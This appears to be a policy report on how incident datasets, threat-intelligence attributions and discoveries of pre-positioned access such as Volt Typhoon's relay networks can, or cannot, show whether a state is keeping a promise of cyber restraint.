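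*On Gaps in Enterprise Cyber Attack Reporting*, by Hajizada and Moore, compares press coverage of attacks with companies' own disclosures. America's Securities and Exchange Commission had encouraged listed companies to disclose significant attacks in their annual filings. Hajizada and Moore found 7,809 companies whose filings between 2017 and 2022 mentioned "cyber", read those of a random 1,300, and found 20 attacks. Hackmageddon, a volunteer project that collects news reports of hacking, had five of the 20. It also had attacks on six other companies in the sample that had not mentioned them in their filings. Only five of the 26 known attacks were in both sources.

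Checking in the other direction gave a similar result. Hackmageddon recorded 110 attacks on listed companies in those years, and the victims mentioned 46 of them in their filings. Most were data breaches and ransomware, which are mainly committed by criminals. The small category of "other intrusions" is probably the closest to espionage, and only 2 of its 13 cases appeared in both sources, compared with 59% of the ransomware cases. That fits with spying being harder to notice than disruption.

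Even published news of incidents is hard to collect in full. The University of Maryland's *Cyber Events Database* counts 13,327 events for 2014 to 2023. Harry and colleagues note that World Bank researchers combined Maryland's data with AI tools that analysed millions of articles, and found more than 30,000 publicly disclosed incidents for the same years.

For utilities, legally required incident reports should be a better source than news. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (2026) warns that datasets built on media reports may misrepresent attacks on critical infrastructure. Its researchers used freedom-of-information requests to obtain the reports that British operators of essential services must send to their regulators. They had to ask each regulator separately because GCHQ, the intelligence agency that receives all the reports, is exempt from such requests. But operators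 must report only incidents that significantly affect the continuity of a service, so a water company that found an intruder who had not disrupted supply might have nothing to report.

### When the counting changes

The number of incidents in a dataset can rise or fall because its maintainers change what they record. EuRepoC recorded 63 operations in April 2023, 15 more than its monthly average. The *Cyber Conflict Briefing* for that month (Bund, Zettl-Schabath et al., 2023) attributes the increase since February primarily to a new rule that coders record every attack on critical infrastructure, whoever was behind it. The briefing dates the change to March, but EuRepoC's methodology page dates it to February. A reviewer would have to resolve this discrepancy before comparing counts from before and after the change.

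The same briefing notes that only two of the 63 operations had a suspected Chinese origin. It suggests that fewer Chinese operations may have met the inclusion rule that month, or that Chinese spies stay hidden so long that their operations come to light later. In 35 of the 63 cases, nobody had publicly settled on a country or an actor, and any number of those could have been Chinese.

EuRepoC's total grows with each fixed version. Version 1.1, from April 2023, had 1,643 incidents, and version 1.2, from May 2024, had 2,889, which is 76% more for a period only about a year longer. Version 1.3 has 3,416, and the live database has passed 4,000, according to SWP, the German research institute that helps to run it. Comparing a baseline from one version with a later figure from another would therefore measure changes in the coding as well as changes in state behavior. DCID has the same problem.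 Its total rose from 266 incidents in version 1.5 to 433 in version 2.0, and the number that targeted the United Kingdom rose by 333%.

Maryland added GDELT, a service that monitors online news in more than 65 languages, to its sources in January 2025. The American share of recorded events was 48.8% for 2014 to 2024 and has been 36.9% since. Harry and colleagues attribute the drop to better coverage of other countries. If another state had promised the United States fewer attacks that year, it could have cited the 12-point fall as evidence of restraint, even though it had done nothing to cause it.

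The new source also made the database vulnerable to outages. GDELT's network failed from 14 June to 1 July 2025, and the university estimates that the database has 40 to 60 fewer records for June than expected, or about a third to a half of its monthly average of 112 events. Maryland warns about this on its web page, but a reviewer who only downloaded the file could mistake the gap for a real drop in incidents.

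### Fewer operations and more victims in 2025

EuRepoC's review of 2025 has the clearest real case of one dataset pointing in two directions. Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger (2026), in *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, report these figures:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations against EU targets | 211 | 179 | −15% |
| EU targets affected | 357 | 388 | +9% |
| Incidents in EU critical infrastructure | 115 | 87 | −24% |
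| Average intensity in the EU, on EuRepoC's scale | 2.8 | 2.6 | −0.2 |
| Operations elsewhere | 583 | 480 | −18% |
| Targets affected elsewhere | 1,045 | 824 | −21% |

The average operation in the EU hit 1.7 targets in 2024 and 2.2 in 2025. Bendiek and colleagues link this increase to attacks on digital suppliers, where one break-in reaches many customers. In a single incident in August 2025, unidentified hackers breached Miljödata, which provides software to Swedish local government, and affected around 200 municipalities and regions. Operations and targets both fell in the rest of the world, so the divergence between them is specific to the EU.

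A government that had promised to carry out fewer operations could cite the first row and its critics could cite the second, both accurately. States did not carry out most of these operations, so the table is not evidence about any one government, but the same disagreement could appear in the figures for a single country.

It is also unclear how much of the fall is real. Bendiek and colleagues took their data on 3 February 2026, a month after the end of 2025, and refer to operations "included" in each year. If that means operations that began in the year, coders had an extra year to record those from 2024, and the 2025 count will keep growing. If it means operations that coders added during the year, recording delays matter less, but some of the 179 took place earlier.

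EuRepoC attributed 34 operations to China in 2025, only four of which targeted EU states. Bendiek and colleagues consider it possible that China is holding back in Europe, but they also think that missing disclosures and attributions hide many of its victims. Security companies tend to describe Chinese campaigns as hitting whole sectors or continents, and EuRepoC's coders cannot turn "Europe" into a list of countries. For 2022 to 2024, the 2024 review found twice as many Chinese operations against targets in "Europe" as against named EU states.

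The earlier figures also weaken the case for restraint. Over those three years, EuRepoC recorded 13 times as many Chinese operations worldwide as against EU states, so the EU's share was about 8%. In 2025 it was four of 34, or about 12%. This suggests that China focused slightly more on the EU, but with only four cases the difference means very little, since correcting one attribution would change the EU count by a quarter.

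### Choosing and freezing a dataset

Riedl and Runge judged EuRepoC the most suitable of their three datasets for studying politically motivated attacks on states. It is also the best starting point for a deal, because it records victims and accusations separately. None of the five datasets can yet provide a baseline for AI-enabled operations, though Harry and colleagues list ways of tracking them among Maryland's future plans. For promises that don't involve AI, the two sides could avoid most of the problems above by settling a few things before they sign.

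1. Pick the unit that fits the promise. A promise to leave certain utilities alone calls for a count of victims. For a promise of fewer operations, the parties should publish campaigns and victims side by side and agree in advance which one decides.
2. Save a dated copy of the data and the codebook, and give it to both sides. EuRepoC warns that its entries change as new information emerges and offers fixed versions for that reason. Its live download has not had full expert review, so it is the wrong file to save. For Maryland and CFR, the parties would have to store their own copies.
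3. Compare years at the same age. The 2026 figures as they stand in February 2027 belong next to the 2025 figures as they stood in February 2026. This is possible only if somebody keeps a copy every year.
4. Write down which groups count as the state, including all their aliases, and whose accusation is enough. Unattributed incidents should have a column of their own, since in some months they are more than half of the total.
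5. Hold the rules still. If the maintainers widen their criteria or add a source, reviewers should recode the baseline or drop the new kind of entry from both periods. Maryland marks which records came through the old method. That helps only if staff still run the old search alongside the new one, which the parties should ask about.
6. Use a second dataset that does not copy from the first, and agree on what happens if the two disagree. CFR and CSIS fail this test as a pair. The sources of money matter too, as they do for RUSI's project: Germany's foreign ministry funds EuRepoC.
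7. Name a substitute. DCID's data stop in 2020 and the CFR timeline in 2023, while a deal might run for ten years. The agreement should provide for the day a project loses its funding, and for outages like Maryland's, by leaving the affected months out of both periods.

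## Reading threat-intelligence reports and attributions

The accusations against states in these datasets usually come from a security company or a government. If a dataset shows fewer Chinese operations than the year before, a reviewer needs to read the reports behind it, because the companies that wrote them may have lost track of the hackers or decided not to name them.

### Which victims each source misses

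Security companies see state hacking mainly through their customers. Mature firms often have full access to hundreds of thousands of machines, according to an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Governments also have signals intelligence, from intercepted communications, and human intelligence, from people with inside knowledge.

| Source | What it shows best | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
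| Telemetry from customers | A known tool appearing on many machines | Anyone who buys a rival's product or none, and devices that cannot run the software |
| Incident response | One intrusion in detail | Victims who never notice, or who cannot pay for an investigation |
| Shared samples, which victims and researchers upload to common collections | The same tool at unrelated victims | Victims whose intruder used stolen passwords and left no file behind |
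| Signals intelligence | The attacker's side, sometimes including orders | Victims of hackers whom the agency is not watching |
| Human intelligence | Who pays for the hacking and why | Nearly everyone, since such sources are few |

Suppose that 12 of the contractor's 40 manufacturers run the same company's security software. That company can report on 12 intrusions at most.

The *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) from TrendAI (Trend Micro's new name for publishing research) describes how North Korean hackers planted malware in Axios in March 2026. Developers download this software package more than 100 million times a week, but TrendAI's telemetry showed just over 100 detections, in 21 countries. That figure is a minimum, and it depends on how many of the people who installed the package were TrendAI customers.

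### From nine break-ins to one country

A box in FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) explains what the American security company meant by calling a hacking group "China-based". Its analysts wrote that they never get a "smoking gun" and instead accumulate many pieces of evidence over time.

Analysts start by grouping intrusions. *Hesperus is Phosphorus* (Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador, 2025) describes how they collect the malware, internet domains and addresses from each break-in and link the cases that share some of these. A cluster of linked cases gets a working label and sometimes, later, a published name. If the nine manufacturers who found the contractor had all been hacked with the same tool, most analysts would put the break-ins in one cluster.

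It can be a mistake to attribute intrusions to one group because they share a tool. Analysts once put every intrusion that involved a tool called Winnti under a single "Winnti Group", and later discovered that several groups were using it. Analysts also make the opposite mistake. FireEye's analysts frequently found that two groups they had tracked separately were the same people. Either correction changes the number of active groups in a company's reports, even if the hackers have changed nothing.

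Tools are less distinctive than their reputation suggests. In *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025) looked for behaviour unique to one group. In ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods, only 52 of 152 groups had a technique that no other group used, though 73% had a program of their own. In Malpedia, a larger catalogue with 800 groups, only 24% had their own program. After combining both catalogues and adding the vulnerabilities each group exploited, they found that 64% of groups still had nothing unique to them. Some tools therefore look like one group's signature only because nobody has documented the others who use them. The study tested single behaviours, so a combination of common ones could still identify a group.

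Infrastructure, meaning the servers and domains that control the malware, is also becoming less useful for attribution. TrendAI describes a group that sends instructions through unsent email drafts in Microsoft 365, so tracing that traffic leads an investigator to Microsoft.

The hours when hackers are active can help narrow down where they are based, but don't settle it. Palo Alto Networks, an American cybersecurity company, reported in February 2026 on hackers who had broken into organisations in 37 countries and whose activity fitted the GMT+8 time zone. That zone includes China, but also Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia.

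Intruders' mistakes can be more revealing. FireEye's examples include language settings inside malware and the names of folders on the programmer's computer, which can remain in the finished program. TrendAI found AI-generated comments in Simplified Chinese in one group's code and took them as a hint of the operator's origin. FireEye argues that intruders who plant false clues often slip up and expose the deception, but this is only partly reassuring because nobody can count the deceptions that worked.

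Analysts then ask who would want to hack these victims and who had the resources to do it. The hackers in Palo Alto's report seemed to start targeting the Czech government after the Czech president met the Dalai Lama, whom Beijing regards as an opponent. A list of forty industrial equipment makers would help an analyst much less, because a dozen governments might want their designs.

Finally, the analysts state how confident they are, usually as low, medium or high. Readers should check which claim the level applies to. Suppose the pump maker's analysts are 80% sure that one group carried out all nine intrusions. Assuming that is true, they are 80% sure that the group works from the suspected country, and assuming both are true, they are 70% sure that the government directs it. The chance that all three claims are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 45%, so the full accusation is slightly more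 likely to be wrong than right.

### Who gave the order

Working hours and language settings show where hackers are and what language they speak, but not who pays them. To find out who pays them, investigators usually need an intercepted order, an informant or a leaked contract, and security companies rarely have any of these.

TrendAI calls groups "China-aligned" or "Russia-aligned", which leaves open whether the government directs them, tolerates them or merely benefits from them. An intrusion by a China-aligned group therefore does not by itself show that China breached an agreement. A drop in these intrusions is also ambiguous, because it could come from hackers whom Beijing never controlled.

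The connection between a government and its hackers can be loose even in a state as centralised as North Korea. TrendAI's researchers have trouble telling the country's hacking groups apart, and they suggest that separate cells share a set of malware and have to finance their own operations. If so, the government may set the goals without ordering any particular theft.

Rented tools also make attribution harder. Researchers found tools written in Persian on a server left open to the internet, which very probably belonged to the Iranian espionage group MuddyWater. The same server held ChainShell, a backdoor rented from a Russian-speaking criminal platform. ChainShell avoids computers set to several languages of the former Soviet Union, as Russian-speaking criminals' malware often does. An investigator who had only the copy on a victim's machine would probably have suspected Russian criminals.

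TrendAI attributes another backdoor, DinDoor, to MuddyWater with medium confidence because it shares code-signing certificates with the group's other tools and has victims in the Middle East. TrendAI's researchers warn that hackers can steal or reuse certificates, and another team has tied the same infrastructure to a ransomware operation. If a state's hackers rent more of their tools, dataset coders will record some of their work as ordinary crime, and the state's recorded total will fall.

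### Which governments the reports leave out

*A tale of two cybers* covers neglected attackers as well as neglected victims. It compares its commercial reports with 71 from independent research centres such as Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto. The commercial reports attributed 40 campaigns against civil society to states, and 35 of these (88%) to just three countries: China (18), Russia (11) and Iran (six). The independent reports attributed six campaigns to those three countries and 11 to others, including three each to Ethiopia and Mexico.

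The gap was wider for commercial spyware, which companies sell to governments for breaking into phones. Only eight commercial reports tracked its use against particular targets, while Citizen Lab documented its use against civil society in 22 countries.

These figures show that whole governments were missing from the commercial record, which therefore cannot supply a baseline for them. They do not show that Ethiopia hacks as much as Russia, because the independent centres look for attacks on activists and 17 campaigns is a small sample.

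The sample ended in 2018, and some companies have since covered more countries. Recorded Future's *Cyber on the Geopolitical Battlefield* lists at least 20 hacking groups that were active in 2025 in 13 countries other than China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The industry's reporting is still skewed overall. Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues (2026), in *The CTI Echo Chamber*, used an AI model to extract the attackers, victims and publishers from 13,308 reports covering two decades. They classed 88% of the 1,626 publishers as niche and found strong regional and sectoral biases even among the major ones. English accounted for 96% of the reports and Chinese for 1%. Part of that skew may come from their sources, since one archive supplied 77% of the files.

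### Pressure to stay quiet and pressure to accuse

The Palo Alto report on the 37-country campaign described the hackers as a "state-aligned group that operates out of Asia" and did not name China. In a Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal (2026), two people familiar with the matter said a draft had connected the group to Beijing. They said the researchers were confident of the link, but executives ordered the change because they feared retaliation against staff in China or clients elsewhere. A month earlier, Reuters had reported that China had banned the software of about 15 American and Israeli security companies, including Palo Alto's.

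Palo Alto first answered, "Attribution is irrelevant." Nicole Hockin, its head of communications, then said that the wording had nothing to do with Chinese procurement rules and that any suggestion otherwise was "speculative and false". She said the wording reflected how best to inform and protect governments.

No one disputes the public wording, but the account of why executives chose it rests on two anonymous sources, and the company denies it. The circumstances still fit the sources' account fairly well. Palo Alto had attributed hacks to China as recently as the previous September, it has five offices there, and outside researchers who read the report tied similar activity to China. In May 2026 hackers exploited a flaw in Palo Alto's own firewalls, and the company again blamed no country, although the evidence seemed to point to China, according to SecurityWeek's *Palo Alto Zero-Day Exploited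 in Campaign Bearing Hallmarks of Chinese State Hacking*.

The company's motive matters less to a reviewer than the effect on the count. A coder who takes the culprit from the company's report would record one of the largest espionage campaigns of the period as "unknown", and China's total would be one lower than under the draft. If other companies with staff in China made the same choice, the total could fall much further without any decline in Chinese hacking.

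Companies also face pressure to accuse more. *If we can’t name China’s cyberattacks, we lose trust in ourselves*, a commentary in ASPI's The Strategist, calls for a "patriotic partnership" between Western governments and industry. A company that took this advice might name China on thinner evidence, and the number of operations attributed to China would rise. Thomas Rid, a historian of attribution at Johns Hopkins University, told Reuters that naming culprits has always carried risks, and that companies with local staff have more to consider.

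### Western operations and China's accusations

Western companies publish little about Western hackers, and less than they used to. Yoffe, Matania and Sommer (2025), in *The rise of responsible behavior*, found that reports on Western groups became fewer and less detailed between 2010 and 2022. They describe a shift from an "Age of Innocence", when business motives drove publication, to a period in which geopolitics increasingly influences what companies publish.

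*The dark hole of 'friendlies' and Western APTs* (2025), a Security Conversations podcast episode by security researchers, debates whether reports on Western operations are scarce because companies censor themselves or because Western spies are better at hiding. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because companies do not publish lists of what they have withheld. When CyberScoop asked Microsoft to explain its policy, the company sent links that did not answer whether it tells the American government about operations it keeps quiet. If Western spies are better at hiding, then a unit from another country, such as China, that became equally careful would also disappear from the reports.

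The gap matters most for a mutual agreement. If Washington and Beijing both promised to stay out of each other's water systems, Western reports could reveal Chinese violations but would probably never reveal American ones. Chinese negotiators would be right to object to using those reports as the only evidence.

Russian and Chinese companies partly fill the gap. The Russian company Kaspersky has long reported on Western operations, and a spokesperson told CyberScoop that it detects malicious programs "regardless of their origin or purpose". Its findings don't always get much coverage. *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media* recounts that Kaspersky once called a campaign by The Mask, a Spanish-speaking group, the world's most advanced, but the group barely made headlines. Kaspersky's work on the attack that disrupted the 2018 Olympics led to more than 2,000 news stories.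 That attack paralysed systems in public view, which may explain the difference better than the attackers' identity does.

China used to complain about American hacking in general terms but now publishes accusations with technical detail. In September 2022 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the security company Qihoo 360 accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. In April 2025 police in Harbin offered rewards for three people whom they named as NSA agents and accused of cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games.

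The reasoning in the 2022 case resembles that of FireEye's analysts. The Chinese investigators found that nearly all the activity fell between nine in the evening and four in the morning in Beijing, which is office hours on the American east coast, and that it stopped at weekends and on American holidays. They also matched tools to ones that had leaked from the NSA in 2016 and 2017. The match is weaker evidence for anything that happened after the leak, because anybody could have had a copy by then. The hours are better evidence, about as good as the GMT+8 clue in Palo Alto's report.

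A reviewer should therefore treat the Chinese reports much like an American government accusation, as claims by an interested party that may well be true. Chinese companies probably see more of what happens on Chinese networks than anyone abroad does, and China's ban on foreign security software will widen that advantage. But their independence is doubtful, as is that of some Russian companies. CNA (2025), an American research organisation, reports that the Russian intelligence services FSB and GRU recruit at the main conference of Positive Technologies, a Russian company that markets itself abroad as a way to avoid depending on one country for cyberdefence.

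When the Reuters story appeared, the Chinese embassy in Washington called attribution "a complex technical issue" and asked for conclusions based on "sufficient evidence". Negotiators could treat this as a sincere request and write one standard of evidence for accusations by both sides.

### Whether many companies make up for one company's gaps

One reason to trust threat intelligence is that its publishers compete, so a company that makes an error or withholds something can expect a rival to notice. In the Palo Alto case, Tom Hegel of SentinelOne, a competitor, publicly assessed the campaign as part of a pattern linked to China. A reviewer following both companies would have had the missing attribution within days.

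However, competitors can only correct each other about activity they have both seen, and that overlap is surprisingly small. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading paid services, of a kind that cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. For 22 hacking groups that both companies claimed to track, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the technical traces, such as domains and file fingerprints, appeared in both services. When a trace did appear in both, one service listed it about a month after the other on average.

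The overlap was low even though Bouwman and colleagues treated a trace as valid for 360 days when looking for matches. This could happen even if the companies agreed about who the groups were, because hackers change servers often and two companies can watch the same group through different victims. But neither company could have confirmed most of what the other reported.

Published names show a similar pattern. Roa and colleagues sorted 3,287 names for hacking groups into 977 clusters of aliases, and 62% of the clusters contained a single name. For each of those, either only one company had noticed the group, or others had noticed it under names that nobody had matched.

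Low overlap between companies' coverage helps with finding intrusions, because companies that look in different places cover more ground together. It helps less with measuring restraint, where the evidence is that nobody found anything. Rivals will dispute a doubtful accusation, but no company publishes a report to correct another's silence, and none of them would see an intrusion at a village waterworks that buys no security software. A decline reported by several companies is stronger evidence than one reported by a single company, provided that they have different customers and at least one of them has nothing to lose in the accused country.

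### What to ask of a report offered as proof of restraint

- How many organisations of the protected kind did the company monitor in each period? A fall from 12 intrusions at waterworks to four means little if two-thirds of the waterworks have changed supplier.
- Has the company caught this kind of operation before, by the same methods? If it has never found an intruder in a water system, its failure to find one this year is no evidence.
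- How many cases did it leave unattributed, or class as crime, in each period? If named Chinese intrusions fell by ten and unnamed ones rose by ten, nothing may have changed except the labels.
- How many cases did it find and not publish? A company could give a total in confidence without identifying a client.
- Has it merged, split or renamed any groups since the baseline?
- What does its stated confidence apply to: that one group did it, that the group is in the country, or that the government gave the order?
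- Does it have staff, offices or sales in the accused state, and who paid for the report?
- Has it ever published a comparable report about its own government or an ally? If not, the other side needs a different source for its half of the agreement.

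## Interpreting discoveries of pre-positioned access

Pre-positioning leaves much less for a victim to notice than theft or disruption does. Hackers who want to be able to cut off a city's water during a war need to get into the utility, make sure they can return, and then do almost nothing for years.

Diplomats have more reason to worry about pre-positioned access than about most other hacking. An agreement cannot recover stolen designs, but a foothold in a water utility remains a threat throughout the negotiations. The damage would come in a crisis, when officials have little time to investigate and good reason to assume the worst. Pre-positioning is also the hardest conduct to measure, because it usually looks the same as spying until the hackers use their access.

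### Volt Typhoon, 2021 to 2026

Microsoft disclosed Volt Typhoon on 24 May 2023, tracing the group's activity in Guam and elsewhere in the United States back to mid-2021. It had only moderate confidence that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. In February 2024 American agencies said they had high confidence that the group was preparing for disruption. They had also found that it had kept access to some victims for at least five years, so its activity began by early 2019. A baseline drawn from Microsoft's disclosure would therefore have wrongly shown no activity by the group in 2019 and 2020.

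The hackers reached their victims through hijacked home and office routers, which made their traffic look ordinary. Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the American telecoms company Lumen, described one such relay network, the KV-botnet, in December 2023. That month the FBI, with court permission, removed the hackers' software from many of the routers. This closed a route into the victims' networks but did not expel the hackers from networks they had already entered.

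A related cluster of devices called JDY, which the hackers used mainly to scan for targets, fell silent for about fifteen days after the December report, according to Lumen's *KV-botnet*. A reviewer who checked then would have seen a complete stop. JDY has more than doubled in size since the takedown, according to Uren's *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (2026). In November 2024 the security company SecurityScorecard said that Volt Typhoon was hijacking old routers again. The company found that the group had hijacked 30% of the visible devices of two Cisco models in 37 days, according to ITPro's *The infamous Volt Typhoon hacker group is back*.

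The American takedown of August 2026 concerned a different group. The Justice Department (2026) seized internet domains behind two tools: QScan, which looks for vulnerable systems, and QTRouter, which disguises where an attack comes from. It attributed both to QTFY, a group employed by a company in Nanjing. *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* (Greig, 2026) lists the action against Volt Typhoon's routers as a separate, earlier operation. The advisory *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, NSA and CNMF, 2026) connects QTFY indirectly to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage group, through a unit of China's Ministry of State Security that did business with both QTFY's company and a firm associated with Salt Typhoon. Lumen's *The infrastructure quartermaster* describes a supplier whose services various Chinese groups used. Volt Typhoon could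 have been a customer, but the takedown is not evidence of how much access Volt Typhoon holds.

The August case also shows how easily officials can overstate the number of organizations that hackers have accessed. The first announcement listed seven federal bodies as victims, including NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate. *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese* (Vicens and Satter, 2026) reported that the department changed "victims" to "targets" two days later. A target may have kept the hackers out. Eight of the 23 entries in the advisory's timeline of QTFY's activity describe unsuccessful attempts. The timeline has no entries between December 2021 and October 2023, but this gap isn't necessarily evidence of restraint, because the agencies call the timeline only a sample.

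Lumen's *Silent Train* (2026), published by Black Lotus Labs on 28 October 2026, describes a second Volt Typhoon relay network. The researchers first saw consistent activity on it in November 2023, shortly before the FBI acted against the KV-botnet, and its use grew afterwards. The hackers build a chain of hijacked devices, use it to enter one target, and then discard it. In *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026), lead researcher Mike Horka says the hackers could build a new chain in under two minutes and that sessions lasted about four hours on average. Lumen notified hundreds of victims over three years, but Horka warned against treating the findings as a "complete census", so there may be many more. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who say the hackers also affected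 Energy Department facilities.

### How long each discovery took

| What came to light | Earliest known activity | Public disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon's intrusions | Mid-2021, later revised to early 2019 or before | May 2023 | About 23 months, or at least 51 on the revised date |
| KV-botnet | February 2022 | December 2023 | 22 months |
| Raptor Train, the relay network of another Chinese group, Flax Typhoon | May 2020 | September 2024 | 52 months |
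| QTFY's hacking | May 2018 | August 2026 | 99 months (QScan and QTRouter may be newer) |
| Silent Train | November 2023 | October 2026 | 35 months |

The start dates for the KV-botnet and Raptor Train come from Uren. All the delays are minimums, because each start date is that of the earliest activity found so far. A review of public evidence one year after each start date would have missed all five.

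In at least two cases, much of the delay before public disclosure came after someone had learned of the activity. Lumen saw Silent Train in its first known month and spent nearly three years tracking it, warning victims and quietly disrupting it before publishing. The FBI had been investigating QTFY since 2018, according to Greig. American officials may therefore have known about operations that no public dataset contained, and a Chinese negotiator could not have checked what those officials knew.

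Parts of the Silent Train campaign became public before anyone publicly tied them to a single relay network. *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (Zorz, 2026) lists the software flaws that the hackers exploited. Reports that attackers were using three of these flaws came out in August 2024, August 2025 and February 2026. A dataset could have recorded these as three unrelated incidents.

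### Judging purpose from the victims

When investigators find access but no sabotage, they usually ask what a spy would want from the victim. SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign* (2025) reports a warning that Salt Typhoon had targeted more than 200 American companies in a campaign that reached 80 countries. The group is best known for breaking into phone companies, which have records of who calls whom, so espionage is enough to explain the choice of target. A town's water utility has little worth spying on, and American agencies relied partly on this reasoning when they concluded in 2024 that Volt Typhoon was preparing for disruption. The hackers had access to one victim, a Massachusetts utility, for nearly a year without its knowledge, according to security vendor MixMode's *Volt Typhoon, Salt Typhoon, APT41*.

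This reasoning is fairly strong for a single utility and weaker for a whole group. The victims of Silent Train include water and energy companies, but also defence contractors, satellite operators and universities that do military research, all of which would interest a spy. They cluster in Hawaii, California and Texas, where the United States has bases and communications links it would need in a Pacific conflict. Lumen's researchers take this clustering as a sign of pre-positioning, but it is also consistent with an effort to learn American war plans. Zetter (2026) reports in *Silent Train* that the hackers took documents about military operations, and Horka told her that he thinks "it's a combination of the two."

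The same problem arises with Salt Typhoon. Hackers with enough control over a phone company to spy on its customers may also be able to cut off their service, so a reviewer who classifies the case as espionage is judging the hackers' intent.

A ban on all access to named utilities would avoid the need to judge an intrusion's purpose, but it would have to define access. Volt Typhoon's hackers prefer to break into the central systems from which a company manages its network, and some of their victims are IT providers that run other companies' systems. One intrusion at such a provider could open dozens of its customers' networks. If a named utility is one of those customers, the state could claim that its hackers never accessed it.

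### Stock and flow

The number of networks a state breaks into in a year is a flow. The number that it could enter today, using access it already has, is a stock. They are related by simple arithmetic:

A state's stock of pre-positioned access at the end of a year equals its stock at the start, plus new intrusions, minus the access that defenders cut off and the access that the state gives up.

Suppose a state has access to 50 networks, breaks into 10 more each year, and loses access to five a year when defenders find and expel its hackers. It then promises to stop breaking into new networks, and keeps its word. If defenders keep finding five of the old footholds a year, the discoveries will continue for ten years.

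The table compares this state, A, with state B, which starts from the same position and makes the same promise but keeps hacking and gets better at hiding it.

| Year after the promise | A: new intrusions | A: found | A: still held | B: new intrusions | B: found | B: still held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 45 | 10 | 5 | 55 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 40 | 10 | 4 | 61 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 35 | 10 | 3 | 68 |
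| 4 | 0 | 5 | 30 | 10 | 2 | 76 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 10 | 1 | 85 |

A reviewer who counted discoveries would see no improvement from A and an 80% fall from B, and would reward the wrong state. In practice, discoveries of A's footholds would probably decline as fewer remained. If defenders found a tenth of the remaining footholds each year, A would still have about half of its original footholds after six years. Discoveries could also rise at first if the agreement prompted utilities to search harder.

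Sorting discoveries by the date of the break-in helps, because every break-in that defenders find in A's case predates the promise. But this pattern takes time to become good evidence. Suppose that a state secretly kept breaking into 10 more networks a year and that defenders found five a year at random among all those it held. The chance that every break-in found would predate the promise is 39% after one year, 6% after two and 0.3% after three. Under these assumptions, finding only older break-ins is weak evidence of restraint after one year but strong evidence after three.

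The assumptions are generous, however. Investigators often cannot date a break-in because the logs have expired or, as in some Volt Typhoon cases, the hackers altered or erased them. New footholds may also be harder to find than old ones. A hacker who leaves after four hours with a working password still has access to the network but may leave nothing on it to find. Cisco Talos, another security team, described malware that extracts the keys protecting a network's traffic. Zorz reports that the group using it shares much of its infrastructure with Silent Train.

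Any promise also has to specify whether it covers new intrusions (the flow) or existing access (the stock). After five years, A has kept a promise to stop breaking into networks but can still get into 25 of them. If the other government mainly fears sabotage in a crisis, it most wants A to give up its access to those 25 networks.

### Why eviction is not restraint

The number of networks a state has access to can fall without any decision by that state, for example when a utility finds an intruder and changes its passwords, or when a company replaces an old router and unknowingly locks a hacker out. A government that lost access to five networks a year this way could present the decline as a concession.

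Takedowns of relay networks are even weaker evidence. They remove a route to the victims that is cheap to replace. Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) quotes an advisory from several countries' agencies that describes such networks as "low-cost, low-risk, deniable". Volt Typhoon already had Silent Train running when it lost the KV-botnet. Horka doubts that a takedown could work against Silent Train, because there is no single network to remove. Hackers can also move to new infrastructure to game a measure, but here the loss of their old route is enough to explain the move.

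The hackers' response to an eviction is more informative. If they try to get back into the same utility the next month, the state has not given up on that target. If they could easily return and do not, that is some evidence of restraint, although they may have chosen another utility instead.

### Denials and a private remark

China denies all of this. In 2023 its foreign ministry called the accusations about Volt Typhoon disinformation. In April 2024 the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center, which has also published accusations against the NSA, said that the group was a ransomware gang and that American agencies had invented its link to Beijing to win larger budgets. Beijing also denied the QTFY accusations, according to Tech Times UK's *Chinese Hacking Platforms Targeted NASA, Hospitals and Power Companies* (2026). The Justice Department corrected the word "victims" the next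 day, which probably helped Beijing's case.

American officials have made denial easier by publishing little evidence. Zetter notes that they spent years calling Volt Typhoon extremely sophisticated without showing much to support it. Lumen's report gives far more detail on methods, but Lumen is an American company that works with American agencies, so Beijing is unlikely to accept it as neutral.

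The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had indirectly linked the infrastructure hacks to American support for Taiwan. The American officials present took the remarks as a tacit acknowledgement and a warning. The account relies on unnamed sources from one side, and a diplomat could make such remarks without confirming any particular intrusion. If the Americans understood the remarks correctly, Beijing saw some value in Washington knowing about the access, because a threat cannot deter a government that is unaware of it.

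A government that publicly denies holding access also cannot announce that it has given any up. The other side would have to look for signs of withdrawal, or the two governments would have to make a private arrangement.

### What could count as evidence of withdrawal

| Sign | What else could explain it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The relay network goes quiet | The hackers are rebuilding it, or have moved to another | Very little |
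| Hackers delete their tools from a victim's network | They clean up after every visit, as on Silent Train | Very little |
| Defenders find only footholds older than the promise | New footholds are better hidden, or nobody can date them | Little after one year, more after three |
| Hackers stop using stolen passwords that still work | They suspect a trap, or are saving the passwords for a crisis | Some, if it happens at many victims |
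| Intelligence shows that officials ordered the hackers to leave or cancelled contracts | Another unit has taken over the work | Considerable, but hard to share |
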